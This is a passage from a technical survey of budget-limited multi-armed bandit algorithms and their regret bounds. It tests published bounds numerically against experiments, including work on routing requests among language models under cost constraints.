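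*Knapsack based Optimal Policies for Budget–Limited Multi–Armed Bandits* (Tran–Thanh, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) considers a learner with a budget B but no separate time limit. An earlier method, a version of explore-then-commit, spends a fixed share of the budget on trials and the rest on the arms that look best. Its regret bound is of order B^(2/3), for the same reason as the T^(2/3) rate. Spending x on trials leaves an error of order 1/√x in the estimates, which adds about B/√x to the regret later. The best x balances this against the amount spent on trials, so it is of order B^(2/3). The best share of the budget is then of order B^(−1/3), or about 10 percent of a budget of 1,000 and 1 percent of a budget of a million. Tran–Thanh and colleagues point out that a good share for one problem can be a poor one for another.

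The KUBE algorithm has no separate trial phase. Before each play, it adds a confidence bonus to every arm's average reward and works out approximately how best to spend the remaining budget if these optimistic values were true. It then picks an arm at random, with probability proportional to how often the arm appears in that plan. On a fixed problem, its regret grows like ln B, where B is the total budget.

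Methods for contextual problems with small budgets have often used a preliminary stage for another purpose, which is to find out how high the price of budget may need to go. SquareCBwK allows prices up to T/B, although a limit of OPT/B would be enough. With a budget of 100 in the running example, T/B is 100 and OPT/B is 4, and the higher limit makes the regret bound about twenty times as large. Han and colleagues therefore estimate OPT/B first:

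1. The learner plays each arm T₀ times, whatever the context, and fits its reward and cost estimators to the results.
2. It plays T₀ more rounds to collect a sample of contexts, and solves the benchmark's linear program for that sample using the estimates.
3. It sets the limit on the price slightly above the resulting estimate of OPT/B and runs SquareCBwK with whatever budget remains.

The estimate of OPT/T, the benchmark's reward per round, is off by about 1/√T₀, so the estimate of OPT is off by about T/√T₀. The budget must be at least that large to keep the error in OPT/B below a constant. The first stage adds no more than the usual regret of order √T only if T₀ is at most about √T, so the budget must be at least of order T^(3/4). At 10,000 rounds, a first stage of 100 rounds leaves an error of about 0.1 per round, or 1,000 in total, and the method needs a budget of 1,000. A longer first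 stage would allow a smaller budget. With T₀ = T^(2/3), or 464 rounds, a budget of about 464 would be enough, but the regret bound would grow at least as fast as T^(2/3).

These figures leave out the number of arms and features. For a linear model with ten arms, 20 features and one resource, the minimum budget in Han and colleagues' analysis is about 15,000 at this horizon, even without constants and logarithms. This is more than the learner could use if every play consumed the maximum amount. Han and colleagues attribute the dependence on the number of arms to the uniform trials in step 1.

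Chzhen and colleagues avoid the preliminary stage with the rule described earlier, which doubles the price step and restarts after too much overspending. The best step is about λ/√T, where λ is the shadow price. Once the step reaches this size, overspending stays too low to trigger another restart, so the final step is less than twice the best one. For example, if the shadow price is 4, the rule doubles the step at most twice.

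Each run between restarts can still overspend by the full threshold, and the learner must set aside money for this before it knows λ. At 10,000 rounds, the reserve must cover fifteen runs, even if only three take place. This is one reason the theorem requires a very large minimum budget.

### Choosing parameters by minimizing a bound

In *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading*, Belloni, Chen and Wei (2026) choose two parameters by minimizing a regret bound. In their setting, a firm sends each request to a language model service, pays for the answer, and decides whether to pay another service for a second answer. It then uses one answer and observes only that answer's reward. Query costs are subtracted from the reward, but total spending has no limit.

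A firm that knew how good each service's answers tend to be would use a reservation index. A service's index is the value the firm's current best answer must have for the expected improvement from querying that service to equal the cost of the query. The firm queries services in descending order of their indices and stops when its best answer so far is worth at least the next index. In an example from the paper, one service costs 0.5 and always gives an answer worth 1, while another costs 0.01 and gives an answer worth 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Their indices are 0.5 and 0.9, so the firm should query the cheaper service first and the other only if the first answer is worth 0. This earns 0.54 per request on average, whereas the best single service earns 0.5.

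The learner has to estimate both the indices and the rewards, and it adds a confidence bonus to each. The formula for the index bonus contains a regularization parameter η₁, which acts like a stock of imaginary past observations. A larger η₁ keeps the bonuses from being huge at first but increases the number that multiplies them later. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the part of the regret bound that comes from the indices is proportional to

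$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{\eta_1}}\,\Big(\sqrt{d_1+\eta_1}+\sqrt{d_2}+\sqrt{\eta_0}\Big),$$

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of features in the index and reward models and η₀ is the corresponding parameter for rewards. If d₂ is no larger than d₁, the best η₁ is of order √d₁. In Belloni and colleagues' simulations, the index model has 101 features and the reward model has 10, so η₁ should be about 10. Setting it ten times too low raises this expression by about 31 percent, and setting it ten times too high raises it by about 20 percent. The best values of η₀ and η₁ don't depend on the horizon.

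The bound is much less useful for setting the overall width of the bonuses. The simulations, with 30,000 requests and three services, use multipliers of 0.001, 0.1 and 1, while the formula in the proof would give a multiplier of at least about 800. With that multiplier, every index would still be practically at its maximum even after 30,000 queries, and the learner would pay all three services for almost every request.

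Belloni and colleagues report the regret for whichever of the three multipliers did best in each setting, but a firm would have to choose the multiplier before seeing the results. When all requests were of the same kind, the learner with bonuses had lower regret than one without them, especially if it had 100 or fewer trial periods beforehand. But one of the three multipliers was 0.001, which is close to having no bonus, so the best of them could hardly do much worse than the learner without bonuses.

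## When regret grows logarithmically and when it must grow like a square root

Without a budget, regret on a fixed problem can grow as slowly as ln T, because the learner only has to find the best arm. With a budget, it may also have to play two or more arms in the right proportions, which it can only estimate. Errors in these estimates may cause regret of order √T, the rate of the worst-case bounds when the budget is proportional to the horizon, but on many problems a learner can do much better by adjusting its plan to the budget it has left.

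### What wrong proportions cost

In the running example, with a budget of 2,500 for 10,000 rounds, the best plan plays A (reward 0.8, cost 1) in a sixth of the rounds and B (reward 0.4, cost 0.1) in the rest. Suppose B's cost is instead random, 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. After 1,000 plays of B, the learner's estimate of its average cost is typically off by about 0.01, which shifts the learner's computed share of A by nearly a percentage point. If the learner keeps to a share one point too high, it runs out of money about 350 rounds early and loses about 124 in reward. If the share is one point too low, it leaves 90 units of budget unspent and loses 40 in reward. More data reduces the error only to order 1/√T, and an error of that size over T rounds lowers the total reward by order √T.

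Li, Sun and Ye (2021), in *The Symmetry between Arms and Knapsacks*, prove an inequality that separates this loss from the loss of playing inferior arms. For a single budget, it is

$$\text{Regret}(T)\ \le\ \sum_a(\lambda c_a+\eta-r_a)\,\mathbb{E}[N_a]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{unspent budget}]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{unused rounds}],$$

where the sum covers the arms outside the best plan. As before, λ and η are the values of an extra unit of budget and an extra round (0.444 and 0.356 in the example). At these prices A and B earn exactly what they use, so playing them in the wrong proportions does no harm in itself. The learner loses only through the money or rounds it has left at the end. The 350 unused rounds, at 0.356 each, account for the loss of 124.

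### Solving the program again

Re-solving means solving the linear program again during play, using the remaining budget and rounds. If the learner has spent 600 after 2,000 rounds instead of the planned 500, it has 1,900 left for 8,000 rounds. Its allowance has fallen from 0.25 to 0.2375 per round, and the new plan lowers A's share from 16.7 to 15.3 percent.

This works because the learner can spread an early deviation over many later rounds. With m rounds left, the allowance in the example is typically off by about 0.43/√m, or 0.04 with 100 left. A mixture of A and B remains the best plan while the allowance is between 0.1 and 1, and bad luck is likely to push it out of that range only in the last few dozen rounds. The resulting loss doesn't grow with the horizon.

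The method comes from revenue management. Xu (2026) reviews that work in *Reoptimization Algorithms for Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* and reports that a plan computed once loses revenue of order √T. Jasin and Kumar showed in 2012 that regularly re-solving for the plan reduces the loss to a constant if the seller knows the demand distribution.

*Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem* (Kumar and Kleinberg, 2022) also gets constant regret with known distributions, but with a different rule. It lets resources refill as well as run down. When there is one resource and the best plan mixes two arms, the policy plays the arm that runs the stock down if the stock is above a threshold, and the arm that builds it up if the stock is below. The threshold is proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds left. It is high enough at first that the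 stock rarely runs out, and it falls towards zero at the end so that little is left.

### The gap between the best plan and the next

A learner that doesn't know the distributions must also find out which arms belong in the best plan. The feasible plans form a region with flat sides, and a linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of this region. In the example, the best corner is the mixture of A and B, which earns 0.467 per round, and the second best is B alone, which earns 0.4. The gap between them is 0.067. If we add the earlier arm C, which earns 0.5 at a cost of 0.55, the second-best corner becomes a mixture of B and C that earns 0.433, and the gap halves.

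Li and colleagues define the gap a little differently. It is the smallest fall in the program's value per round that results from either removing one arm in the best plan or penalizing leftovers of one resource that the plan does not use up. In both versions of the example, this gives the same number.

They also require the best plan to be unique and non-degenerate. A plan is non-degenerate if the number of arms it uses equals the number of resources it exhausts, counting time as a resource. With a budget of exactly 1,000, the example is degenerate because playing only B, a single arm, exhausts both the money and the rounds. With slightly less money, the best plan would include the null arm, and with slightly more, it would include A. Li and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small change to the numbers removes the degeneracy, but the best plan then uses one of its arms very rarely,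 and their bound gets worse as that arm is used less.

### Four logarithmic bounds

Flajolet and Jaillet (2015), in *Logarithmic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks*, proved logarithmic bounds for four kinds of problem:

1. There is one resource with random costs and no time limit.
2. There are any number of resources, and every arm's costs are fixed.
3. There is a time limit and one other resource with random costs, and the program is non-degenerate.
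4. There are any number of resources with random costs, under a stronger non-degeneracy condition.

The table compares their result with three later ones.

| Result | Main conditions | Growth of regret | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flajolet and Jaillet | One of the four cases above | ln T / gap | Best dynamic policy |
| Li and colleagues | Unique, non-degenerate program | ln T / gap² | Best dynamic policy |
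| Sankararaman and Slivkins | One resource besides time, a single best arm | ln T / gap, or ln T / gap² if the arm's cost is very close to the allowance | Best fixed mixture |
| Kumar and Kleinberg | Unique program, no arm's cost equal to the allowance | ln T / gap² | Fluid benchmark |

Flajolet and Jaillet's bound contains the number of arms raised to the power of the number of resources. With ten arms, this factor is 100 for two resources and 100,000 for five. Their algorithm also requires advance knowledge of some features of the problem. Li and colleagues remove both drawbacks, but their bound depends on the squared gap. Kumar and Kleinberg say that nobody knows whether a bound can avoid both the exponential factor and the square.

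Li and colleagues' learner first plays all arms in turn until it has identified which arms the best plan uses and which resources that plan exhausts. It then plays those arms to use up those resources. Sankararaman and Slivkins (2020), in *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis*, object that this method has no worst-case guarantee. If the gap is tiny, the first phase may take up most of the horizon.

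Their own analysis covers an existing algorithm that solves an optimistic version of the program in every round, using high estimates of rewards and low estimates of costs. The algorithm keeps the usual worst-case bound on every problem and doesn't need to know whether the conditions for logarithmic regret hold. But those conditions are narrow. The running example meets them with a budget of 500, when the best plan is to play B until the money is gone, but not with a budget of 2,500.

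### A disputed lower bound

Sankararaman and Slivkins argue that both of their conditions are essentially necessary. They take a problem in which the best plan gives a substantial share to each of two arms, or in which there are several resources besides time. They state that, under some further assumptions, every learner has regret of order √T on at least one of two problems whose expected rewards and costs differ from the original's by only about 1/√T. In their construction, the two problems differ in the average cost of the more expensive arm. They call for playing the arms in different proportions, but the learner can't reliably tell them apart in T rounds.

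This conflicts with the other three results in the table, which allow mixtures. It also does not account for a learner's ability to respond to its own spending. In one example from a family given by Sankararaman and Slivkins, the allowance is 0.2 per round, a cheap arm earns 0.4 at a cost of 0.1, and a costly arm earns 0.7 at an average cost of 0.4. Without estimating anything, a learner could play the costly arm whenever its total spending is at or below the allowance so far, and the cheap arm otherwise. Its spending would never exceed the allowance by more than the cost of one play, and would rarely fall far below it, because the costly arm uses more than the allowance on average. The learner would therefore finish with little money and time left, whatever the horizon, and by Li and colleagues' inequality its regret would stay below a constant. The same rule works equally well if the costly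 arm's average cost is 0.39.

The lower bound therefore can't hold as stated. Sankararaman and Slivkins say that Li and colleagues' bound is at least √T wherever theirs applies, because it also depends on quantities such as the smallest share in the best plan. But in this example that share is a third and the gap is 0.1 at every horizon, so Li and colleagues' bound is logarithmic. Having to find out which two arms to mix adds regret of order ln T.

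As in the setting without a budget, regret of order √T is unavoidable over a whole class of problems because the class contains problems whose gap is about 1/√T.

### What a fixed mixture hides

Sankararaman and Slivkins measure regret against the best fixed mixture of arms, which draws an arm with the same probabilities in every round. Kumar and Kleinberg point out that this benchmark can fall short of the best dynamic policy by order √T.

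In the original running example, where costs are fixed, drawing A with probability one sixth falls about 25 units short of the fluid benchmark, while the best dynamic policy falls only a quarter of a unit short. Lowering the probability to 16.4 percent reduces the mixture's shortfall to about 19, which is roughly the best a fixed mixture can do. Over a million rounds, the best fixed mixture's shortfall is about 190, so a learner with no regret against that mixture could still earn about 190 less than a better policy.

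Sankararaman and Slivkins's logarithmic bound doesn't cover that case, but it covers the degenerate one, where the budget is 1,000 and B's cost is random. Playing B in every round earns about 48 less than the fluid benchmark. The best dynamic policy recovers about 5 of this by switching to A near the end whenever B has cost less than expected. Both the shortfall and the amount recovered grow like √T. The hidden loss is small here, and it disappears when B's cost is far from the allowance.

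The fluid benchmark can also mislead in the opposite direction. Kumar and Kleinberg describe a problem with one real arm, which always earns 1 and on average uses exactly as much of a resource as arrives. If the stock starts at zero and each play is equally likely to raise or lower it by 1, the learner must skip a round whenever the stock is empty, which adds one unit. The learner then skips about 80 of the first 10,000 rounds and 800 of the first million. The fluid benchmark uses only average resource changes and so includes no skips. Even a learner that knows the reward and resource distributions therefore has regret of order √T against it, but no regret against the best dynamic policy.

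*On the Re-Solving Heuristic for (Binary) Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2022) finds a similar division when the distributions are unknown. The learner sees a context and decides whether to act. It knows how the context and an outside factor, such as a rival's bid in an auction, determine the reward and cost, but not how likely each context or factor is. With finitely many contexts and a program whose solution is unique and non-degenerate, regret against the fluid benchmark stays below a constant if the learner sees the factor in every round, since it then learns without exploring. If it sees the factor only when it acts, and the factor has a discrete distribution, the bound grows like ln T. For general programs with discrete distributions, the bound is of order √T, up to logarithms. In the paper's experiments with a degenerate program, regret grew like √T even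 when the learner saw the factor in every round.

### Learning rewards for several types of customer

In August 2026 Xu combined re-solving with learning about rewards that depend on the context. The learner assigns each arriving customer to a product or turns the customer away. In every round it solves the program with optimistic estimates of the rewards and the current allowance of each resource. Xu's bound on total regret is of order (ln T)³, so average regret is of order (ln T)³/T. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

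- There are finitely many types of customer, at most one customer arrives per round, and the learner knows the probability of each type.
- Each product uses a fixed and known amount of each resource, and the stocks are proportional to T.
- The expected reward is a linear function of the customer's and product's features, scaled to be at most 1, and the noise is bounded and averages zero.
- The program has a unique set of shadow prices, and the price of every resource is above zero.

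The linearity assumption does not restrict the average rewards for the customer–product pairs, because Xu gives each product as many features as there are products and assumes these lists of features are linearly independent. For the same reason, the learner finds out nothing about one product from sales of another.

The last assumption excludes degenerate programs, such as the running example with a budget of exactly 1,000, where any price between 0.444 and 4 is a valid shadow price. It also excludes problems in which some resource is plentiful, such as the same example with a budget above 10,000. Xu says this assumption cannot be relaxed with the paper's techniques.

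Xu compares the result with earlier bounds for contextual problems, under which average regret is of order 1/√T, up to logarithms. Those bounds don't require unique prices. Ignoring constants, the new bound's (ln T)³ falls below √T only after about 24 million rounds. At 10,000 rounds, (ln T)³ is 781 and √T is 100. The constants delay the crossover much further. With three types of customer and five products, as in Xu's simulations, the largest term of the bound is at least 14 million at 10,000 rounds.

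One step of the proof needs repair because it equates expected spending in each round with the current allowance, but a learner with poor estimates may choose a plan that leaves some of a resource unused. Such rounds should be rare, so the rate may well still hold. In simulations with a horizon of 10,000, total loss grew roughly in proportion to ln T, and versions without re-solving did substantially worse.

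### Settling for a target

Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, published in October, ask for less than the best reward. The operator of a cloud service, for example, may only need to answer 95 percent of requests within 100 milliseconds, and gain little from doing better. Write S for the target and r(π_t) for the expected reward of the mixture that the learner uses in round t. Satisficing regret is

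$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{S-r(\pi_t),\,0\}\Big].$$

In the running example, the best plan earns 0.467 per round, and only one share of A achieves this. A target of 0.42 allows any share from 5 to 16.7 percent. At 5 percent, the learner would have 1,050 of its budget left over, so random costs would be very unlikely to exhaust it.

Feng and colleagues' method first sets aside a reserve of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. It runs an ordinary learner for a while, averages the mixtures the learner used, and adds some plays of the null arm to reduce spending. It then plays the resulting mixture as long as the data indicate that it meets both the target and the spending limit. If either test fails, the method starts again with a longer learning period.

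If the target is below the best attainable average, satisficing regret stays below a constant for any horizon. With K arms, d resources and a suitable learner, this constant is of order dK divided by the margin between the best average and the target, up to logarithmic factors. Sankararaman and Slivkins had already shown that their algorithm's expected reward is ε or more below the benchmark's average in at most about K ln T/ε² rounds. Adding up these shortfalls gives satisficing regret of order K ln T divided by the margin, so the new method removes the factor ln T. If the target is unattainable, the new method's ordinary regret is still of order √(dKT), up to logarithmic factors.

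Low ordinary regret does not guarantee low satisficing regret. Feng and colleagues give the example of an arm that earns 1 at a cost of 1, with a budget of T/2 and a target of ¼. A learner that alternates between this arm and the null arm earns as much as any policy can, but falls ¼ short in every second round, for a total of T/8. If it instead chose between the two arms by a fair coin toss in each round, every round would have an expected reward of ½ until the budget ran out. The distinction matters when each round serves a different person. Conversely, a learner that earns exactly 0.42 per round in the running example has no satisficing regret but an ordinary regret of 467 over 10,000 rounds.

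The reserve is large at short horizons. Under the published formula, the reserve for one resource is about 4,400 at 10,000 rounds, more than the example's whole budget, and it falls below the budget only beyond about 35,000 rounds. Feng and colleagues also simulated a shop with limited stock over 500 to 6,000 customers. Their algorithm's satisficing regret levelled off after at most about 1,000 customers, while that of a version of Thompson sampling kept rising. The target of 1 per customer was easy to meet, since the best plan earned about 2.5 and seven of the ten available prices earned more than 1 from the average customer.

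## When a sublinear bound is informative in practice

We can judge whether a regret bound is informative by substituting the actual horizon, number of arms, budget and constants, then comparing the result with the largest regret any policy could have. A bound above that maximum is vacuous, because even a policy that always picks the worst option satisfies it. Sublinear growth guarantees only that the bound will fall below the maximum at some horizon, which may be far longer than the actual one.

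### Putting numbers into a bound

With two arms whose expected rewards differ by Δ, any policy's expected regret over T rounds is at most TΔ. UCB1's gap-dependent bound drops below TΔ only after about 7,100 rounds if Δ = 0.1, and after about 1.1 million if Δ = 0.01. As Δ shrinks, the bound grows like 1/Δ while TΔ falls, so a gap one tenth as large requires more than a hundred times as many rounds before the bound is informative.

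Beating the worst possible policy is a low standard, since choosing between the two arms by coin toss has an expected loss of only TΔ/2 without any learning. For Δ = 0.1, UCB1's bound falls below TΔ/2 only after about 15,400 rounds, and it guarantees an expected loss of less than a tenth of the maximum only after about 91,400 rounds.

The comparison also depends on what the designer knows about the rewards. UCB1's gap-free bound for two arms and 10,000 rounds is about 2,440, which is informative if the designer knows only that the total reward can't exceed 10,000. But a website that is certain its click rates lie between 0 and 10 percent can't lose more than 0.1 expected clicks per visitor, or 1,000 in total. For this website, the bound is vacuous until about 71,700 visitors have come.

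With a budget, the largest possible loss is OPT, but the decision-maker may already have a safe plan. In the running example, a learner who plays only the cheap arm B falls 667 short of the fluid benchmark. Badanidiyuru and colleagues' worst-case bound, with its unknown constant set to 1, is 1,155. That is a quarter of OPT, so the bound isn't vacuous, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner will do as well as someone who knows B is affordable and plays only B.

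If a paper gives only a rate, we can calculate how large the missing constant may be before the bound becomes vacuous. For a bound of order √(KT) with ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the product of the constant and the omitted logarithmic factors must stay below about 32. In several of the bounds described earlier, these factors exceed such limits.

### Greedy policies over a few thousand rounds

An algorithm can be good even if its bound is vacuous, so we also need to know how algorithms perform at short horizons. In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a large comparison, along with a policy designed to stop exploring.

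The pure greedy policy plays each arm once and then always plays the arm with the highest average. Suppose two coins come up heads 60 and 50 percent of the time. If the better coin's first toss is tails and the other's is heads, the better coin's average stays at zero and the policy never tosses it again. This happens in a fifth of all runs, so expected regret is at least 0.02 per round, or 200 over 10,000 rounds.

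Zhou and colleagues make this mistake less likely by giving every arm imaginary past results. After playing each arm once, their regularized greedy rule plays the arm with the highest score

$$\frac{S_a+\alpha}{N_a+\beta},$$

where S_a is the number of successes in N_a plays, and α and β add imaginary successes and trials. With α = 3 and β = 2, an arm that has succeeded 6 times in 10 scores 0.75, and one that has succeeded 60 times in 100 scores 0.62. The extra credit fades as the learner plays the arm. Unlike UCB1's confidence bonus, it does not grow while an arm goes unplayed, so the learner eventually settles on one arm for good.

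That arm may be the wrong one, and regret is then linear in T. For two arms, write M = α − r*β for the margin by which the imaginary results favor even the best arm. Apart from correction terms, the regret bound is

$$M+\frac{T\Delta}{2}\exp\Big(-\frac{2M\Delta}{r^*(1-r^*)}\Big).$$

The first term is the regret from taking longer to give up on the inferior arm, and the second is the expected loss from settling on it. A larger margin raises the first term in proportion but reduces the second exponentially. For the two coins and 10,000 rounds, the best margin is about 7.2, which gives a regret of about 8.4 and a 0.12 percent chance of settling on the wrong coin. With the same margin and a million rounds, the formula gives a regret of 127, so the best margin depends on the horizon.

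The correction terms vanish only as the margin grows and the gaps shrink at a matching rate, and their size at a given margin is unknown. The result therefore holds at a fixed horizon but is not a fully explicit finite-time bound. Zhou and colleagues checked it against simulations of 5,000 rounds with two or ten arms. The result tracked the actual regret closely, although the upper curve fell slightly below the regret in a few cases.

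Choosing the best margin requires the expected rewards, which the learner doesn't have. The practical versions estimate them during play and recalculate α and β each time the most-played arm's play count doubles. One version is given the horizon, and another uses a guess that grows over time. The theorem covers only fixed values of α and β, so it doesn't apply directly to either version.

The main experiment had 24 configurations, which combined two or five arms, six horizons from 600 to 1,600 rounds per arm, and two ways of drawing the arms' success rates. The first drew them uniformly between 0.01 and 0.99. The second divided a Poisson random number with mean 10 by 30, which gives rates around one third and smaller gaps between arms. In each configuration, Zhou and colleagues drew 100 problems and ran every policy 5,000 times on each. The 13 baselines included pure greedy, two policies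 that sometimes choose at random, UCB1, KL-UCB, Thompson sampling and two forms of explore-then-commit.

The table shows the average regret of some of these policies with two arms.

| Policy | Growth on a fixed problem | Uniform, T = 1,200 | Uniform, T = 3,200 | Poisson, T = 1,200 | Poisson, T = 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure greedy | T | 42.5 | 112 | 43.1 | 114 |
| Random choice in 10% of rounds | T | 23.4 | 56.1 | 15.2 | 29.2 |
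| Explore-then-commit | T^(2/3) | 25.2 | 46.9 | 14.9 | 25.8 |
| UCB1 | ln T | 21.4 | 32.6 | 22.8 | 40.6 |
| Thompson sampling | ln T | 6.0 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| Regularized greedy, known horizon | Not proved | 4.1 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |

The growth rates sometimes predict these results well. With uniform success rates, making the horizon 2.7 times longer raises pure greedy's regret by almost the same factor, but raises Thompson sampling's by less than a third.

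With Poisson rates, however, the policy that never stops exploring at random loses 29.2 over 3,200 rounds, and UCB1 loses 40.6. Regret is linear for the first policy and logarithmic for the second, so UCB1 must eventually lose less. But when Zhou and colleagues extended the horizon from 2,800 to 3,200 rounds, UCB1 lost another 2.9 and the random policy another 2.6, so the gap was still growing at the end of the experiment. With five arms and 8,000 rounds, UCB1 lost 225 and the random policy lost 149.

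A policy can also have the right form for logarithmic regret but the wrong constant. One rival policy chose at random with probability 1/t in round t, or about seven times in 3,200 rounds. For a gap of 0.1, the logarithmic guarantee described earlier requires a probability more than 800 times as high. This policy lost 67.2 on the Poisson problems, more than twice as much as the policy that chose at random with a fixed probability of 10 percent.

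These experiments also show the difference between a loose bound and a poor algorithm. On the Poisson problems with 3,200 rounds, picking arms by coin toss would lose about 190 on average. Taking the smaller of UCB1's bound and TΔ for each problem gives an average of about 240. UCB1 actually lost 40.6, so its bound is about six times too high and makes a useful algorithm look worse than guessing. But Thompson sampling lost only 13.8, so UCB1 also explores far more than it needs to on these problems.

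Regularized greedy with a known horizon had the lowest regret of all implementable policies in all 24 configurations. On average, its regret was 13.5 percent below that of the best competing policy that finished, and the version without a known horizon was 10.2 percent below. The 13.5 percent slightly overstates the advantage because information-directed sampling, one of the two strongest competitors, exceeded a 24-hour time limit in five configurations with five arms. In the Poisson problems, the advantage rises from 8.4 to 20.5 percent when information-directed sampling doesn't finish. Without those five configurations, the average advantage is about 12.6 percent. With five arms and 5,000 rounds, regularized greedy took 20 seconds per Poisson problem, while information-directed sampling took nearly 20 hours.

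These tests used only rewards of 0 or 1, with no contexts and no budget. The results are averages over problems drawn from two distributions. A policy that occasionally settles permanently on the wrong arm can do well on average and still be a bad choice where a single failed run would do serious harm.

### Routing under a hard budget

Much of the recent evidence on learning with budgets comes from routing requests among language models. For each request, a firm must choose one of several models that differ in price and ability. Each model is an arm and each request is a round.

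In *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) study a firm with a fixed budget for a known number of tasks. The firm tries to solve as many tasks as possible. The price of each LLM call depends on the length of the answer, which the firm learns only afterwards. Service stops after the call that uses up the budget, but the answer to that call still counts.

Average costs are a poor guide when one call can end the service. In an example from the paper, model P always costs 4 per call and solves a task 75% of the time. Model R always solves the task, and costs 1 per call 80% of the time and 9 otherwise. R has the higher success rate and the lower average cost (2.6), so the linear program behind the fluid benchmark would always choose it. But with a budget of 7.5, a single call that costs 9 ends the service. The best first call, found by working backwards from the last task,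 is to R if one or two tasks remain, to P if three to six remain, and to R again if seven or more remain. With three tasks, starting with P solves 2.55 tasks on average, and starting with R solves 2.44. With many tasks, the budget will run out anyway, and several cheap calls to R solve more tasks than one safe call to P.

Regret bounds for knapsack problems are usually stated with costs scaled so that the highest is 1. The budget in this example is then about 0.83, and the term OPT√(K/B) alone exceeds OPT. A budget therefore has to be large compared with the most expensive single call for these bounds to be informative, however many tasks there are.

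Qin and colleagues' policy adjusts a price according to spending, like the pricing rule described earlier, but estimates costs cautiously rather than optimistically. To make these estimates, it divides possible answer lengths into J intervals and predicts the chance that an answer will run past each boundary. A separate rule decides whether to retry a failed task, up to four attempts in total.

With a budget of 2.5 cents for the whole series of tasks, the policy solved an average of 216.2 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH500, while the best competing method solved 100.8. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the averages were 85.0 and 29.8. At the largest budgets, the policy's lead over the best budget-aware method shrank to 2.6 tasks on MATH500 and 4.6 on GPQA. The retry rule accounted for much of the performance at tight budgets. Removing it at a budget of 5 cents reduced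 the number solved from 291 to 192 on MATH500 and from 130 to 63 on GPQA.

Qin and colleagues don't prove a regret bound, so none of this tests one. Their theorem limits how far the cautious cost estimate exceeds the true cost level it aims to cover. The limit is of order 1/J + √(ln J/n), where n is the number of past calls to the model, so a finer grid helps only with enough data. The experiments broadly agree, since four intervals did better than 16 or 32. But they don't show that the theorem's conditions hold, because the confidence widths were tuned and the starting data was reused. Qin and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole policy, with its prices and retries, to future work.

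The policy solved 682 of 844 programming problems for 81 cents, while a commercial router's default setting solved 623 for $22.86. The router's cost-saving setting solved 732 for $1.62, more than the policy solved at any of the four larger budgets. There was only one run at each budget, and failed connections affected the policy's runs at those larger budgets.

### Routing algorithms with regret bounds

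Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, do prove a regret bound of order √T. Their router minimizes spending, and the constraint is on quality. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − ε of answers must satisfy the user. The router puts a price on satisfaction, which rises whenever users are less satisfied than a target. To allow for bad luck, the target is higher than the required share by a buffer of

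$$\rho=\frac{5\sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)}}{\sqrt T}.$$

The theorem holds only for horizons above some T₀, which the paper doesn't calculate, but the buffer shows that it is large. The experiments require 80 percent satisfaction with 95 percent probability, usually across 1,000 requests. At that horizon, the formula adds a buffer of 47 percentage points, which raises the target to an impossible 127 percent. The weight on satisfaction would then rise even if every user were satisfied, and the router would increasingly choose the most reliable model regardless of cost. The target falls below 100 percent only for horizons above about 5,500 requests. A later step in the proof needs at least 21,900, even if the router has a fallback model that never fails.

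The experiments stop at 2,000 requests, use a buffer about a tenth as large, and multiply the theoretical confidence width by 0.005. In simulations, this modified router met the quality requirement about as often as intended, while versions without the buffer or the changing price almost never did. Its extra cost compared with an informed router also grew more slowly than the number of requests. These results are good reasons to take the design seriously, but the theorem does not apply to the modified router.

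A similar change of constants appears in work on choosing which models to offer at all. Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, consider a provider that can run at most m models at once and can replace them only at the start of each of S stages, while new models keep appearing. If N models appear in total, regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{mST\ln(NT/\delta)}+\frac{NT}{mS}.$$

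The first term comes from learning which of the running models to use, and the second from the delay in trying new ones. With the best number of stages and enough room for new models, the bound grows like T^(2/3). Li and Li prove that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in the worst case.

The paper does not evaluate the bound for its experiment but gives enough information to do so. The experiment had 36,497 queries and 11 models, with up to five models available at a time and a new stage every 1,000 queries. At 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 12,500 without its constant, so a constant of 3 would push it above the number of queries and make it vacuous. The theorem also requires a confidence parameter of order ln(NT/δ), which is about 16 here, but the experiments use 0.1. For a model with an average score of 0.5 after 1,000 queries, using the smaller value reduces the confidence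 width from about 0.21 to 0.014.

The rate was still useful for choosing the design. It suggests about T^(1/3) stages and room for about N^(2/3) models, which here means 33 stages and five models. Of the stage lengths Li and Li tested, 1,000 queries, or about 37 stages, gave the lowest regret. The theory doesn't specify the constants in these recommendations, so the close agreement must be partly luck.

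Models and requests can also change during use. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, propose a router that estimates quality and costs only from the most recent W requests. The data come from audits, in which the firm runs a small share of requests through every model. A short window gives noisy estimates, while a long one includes outdated results. With the best window, the part of regret due to change grows like T^(2/3)V^(1/3), where V measures the total amount of change. The benchmark must stay within its allowance in each period, so it can't save budget for later.

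Lee and Wong tested the router on 4,800 simulated requests with two abrupt changes. It earned 97.6 percent of what a router with full knowledge of current conditions earned. A router that used all past data earned the same percentage, and one that stopped learning after the first 400 requests still earned 96.9 percent. The experiment therefore hardly tests the advantage that the theorem predicts. The router also changed its prices about four times as fast as the theorem prescribes.

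The theorem's assumptions are far from satisfied at this scale. The theorem requires the error in every estimate to be at most a quarter of the smallest resource use, and in the simulation this limit is about 0.03. The paper's formula gives an error of 0.8 times an unspecified constant, even when conditions don't change. If that constant is 1, the router would need about 600 times as many audited requests in each window to meet this limit.

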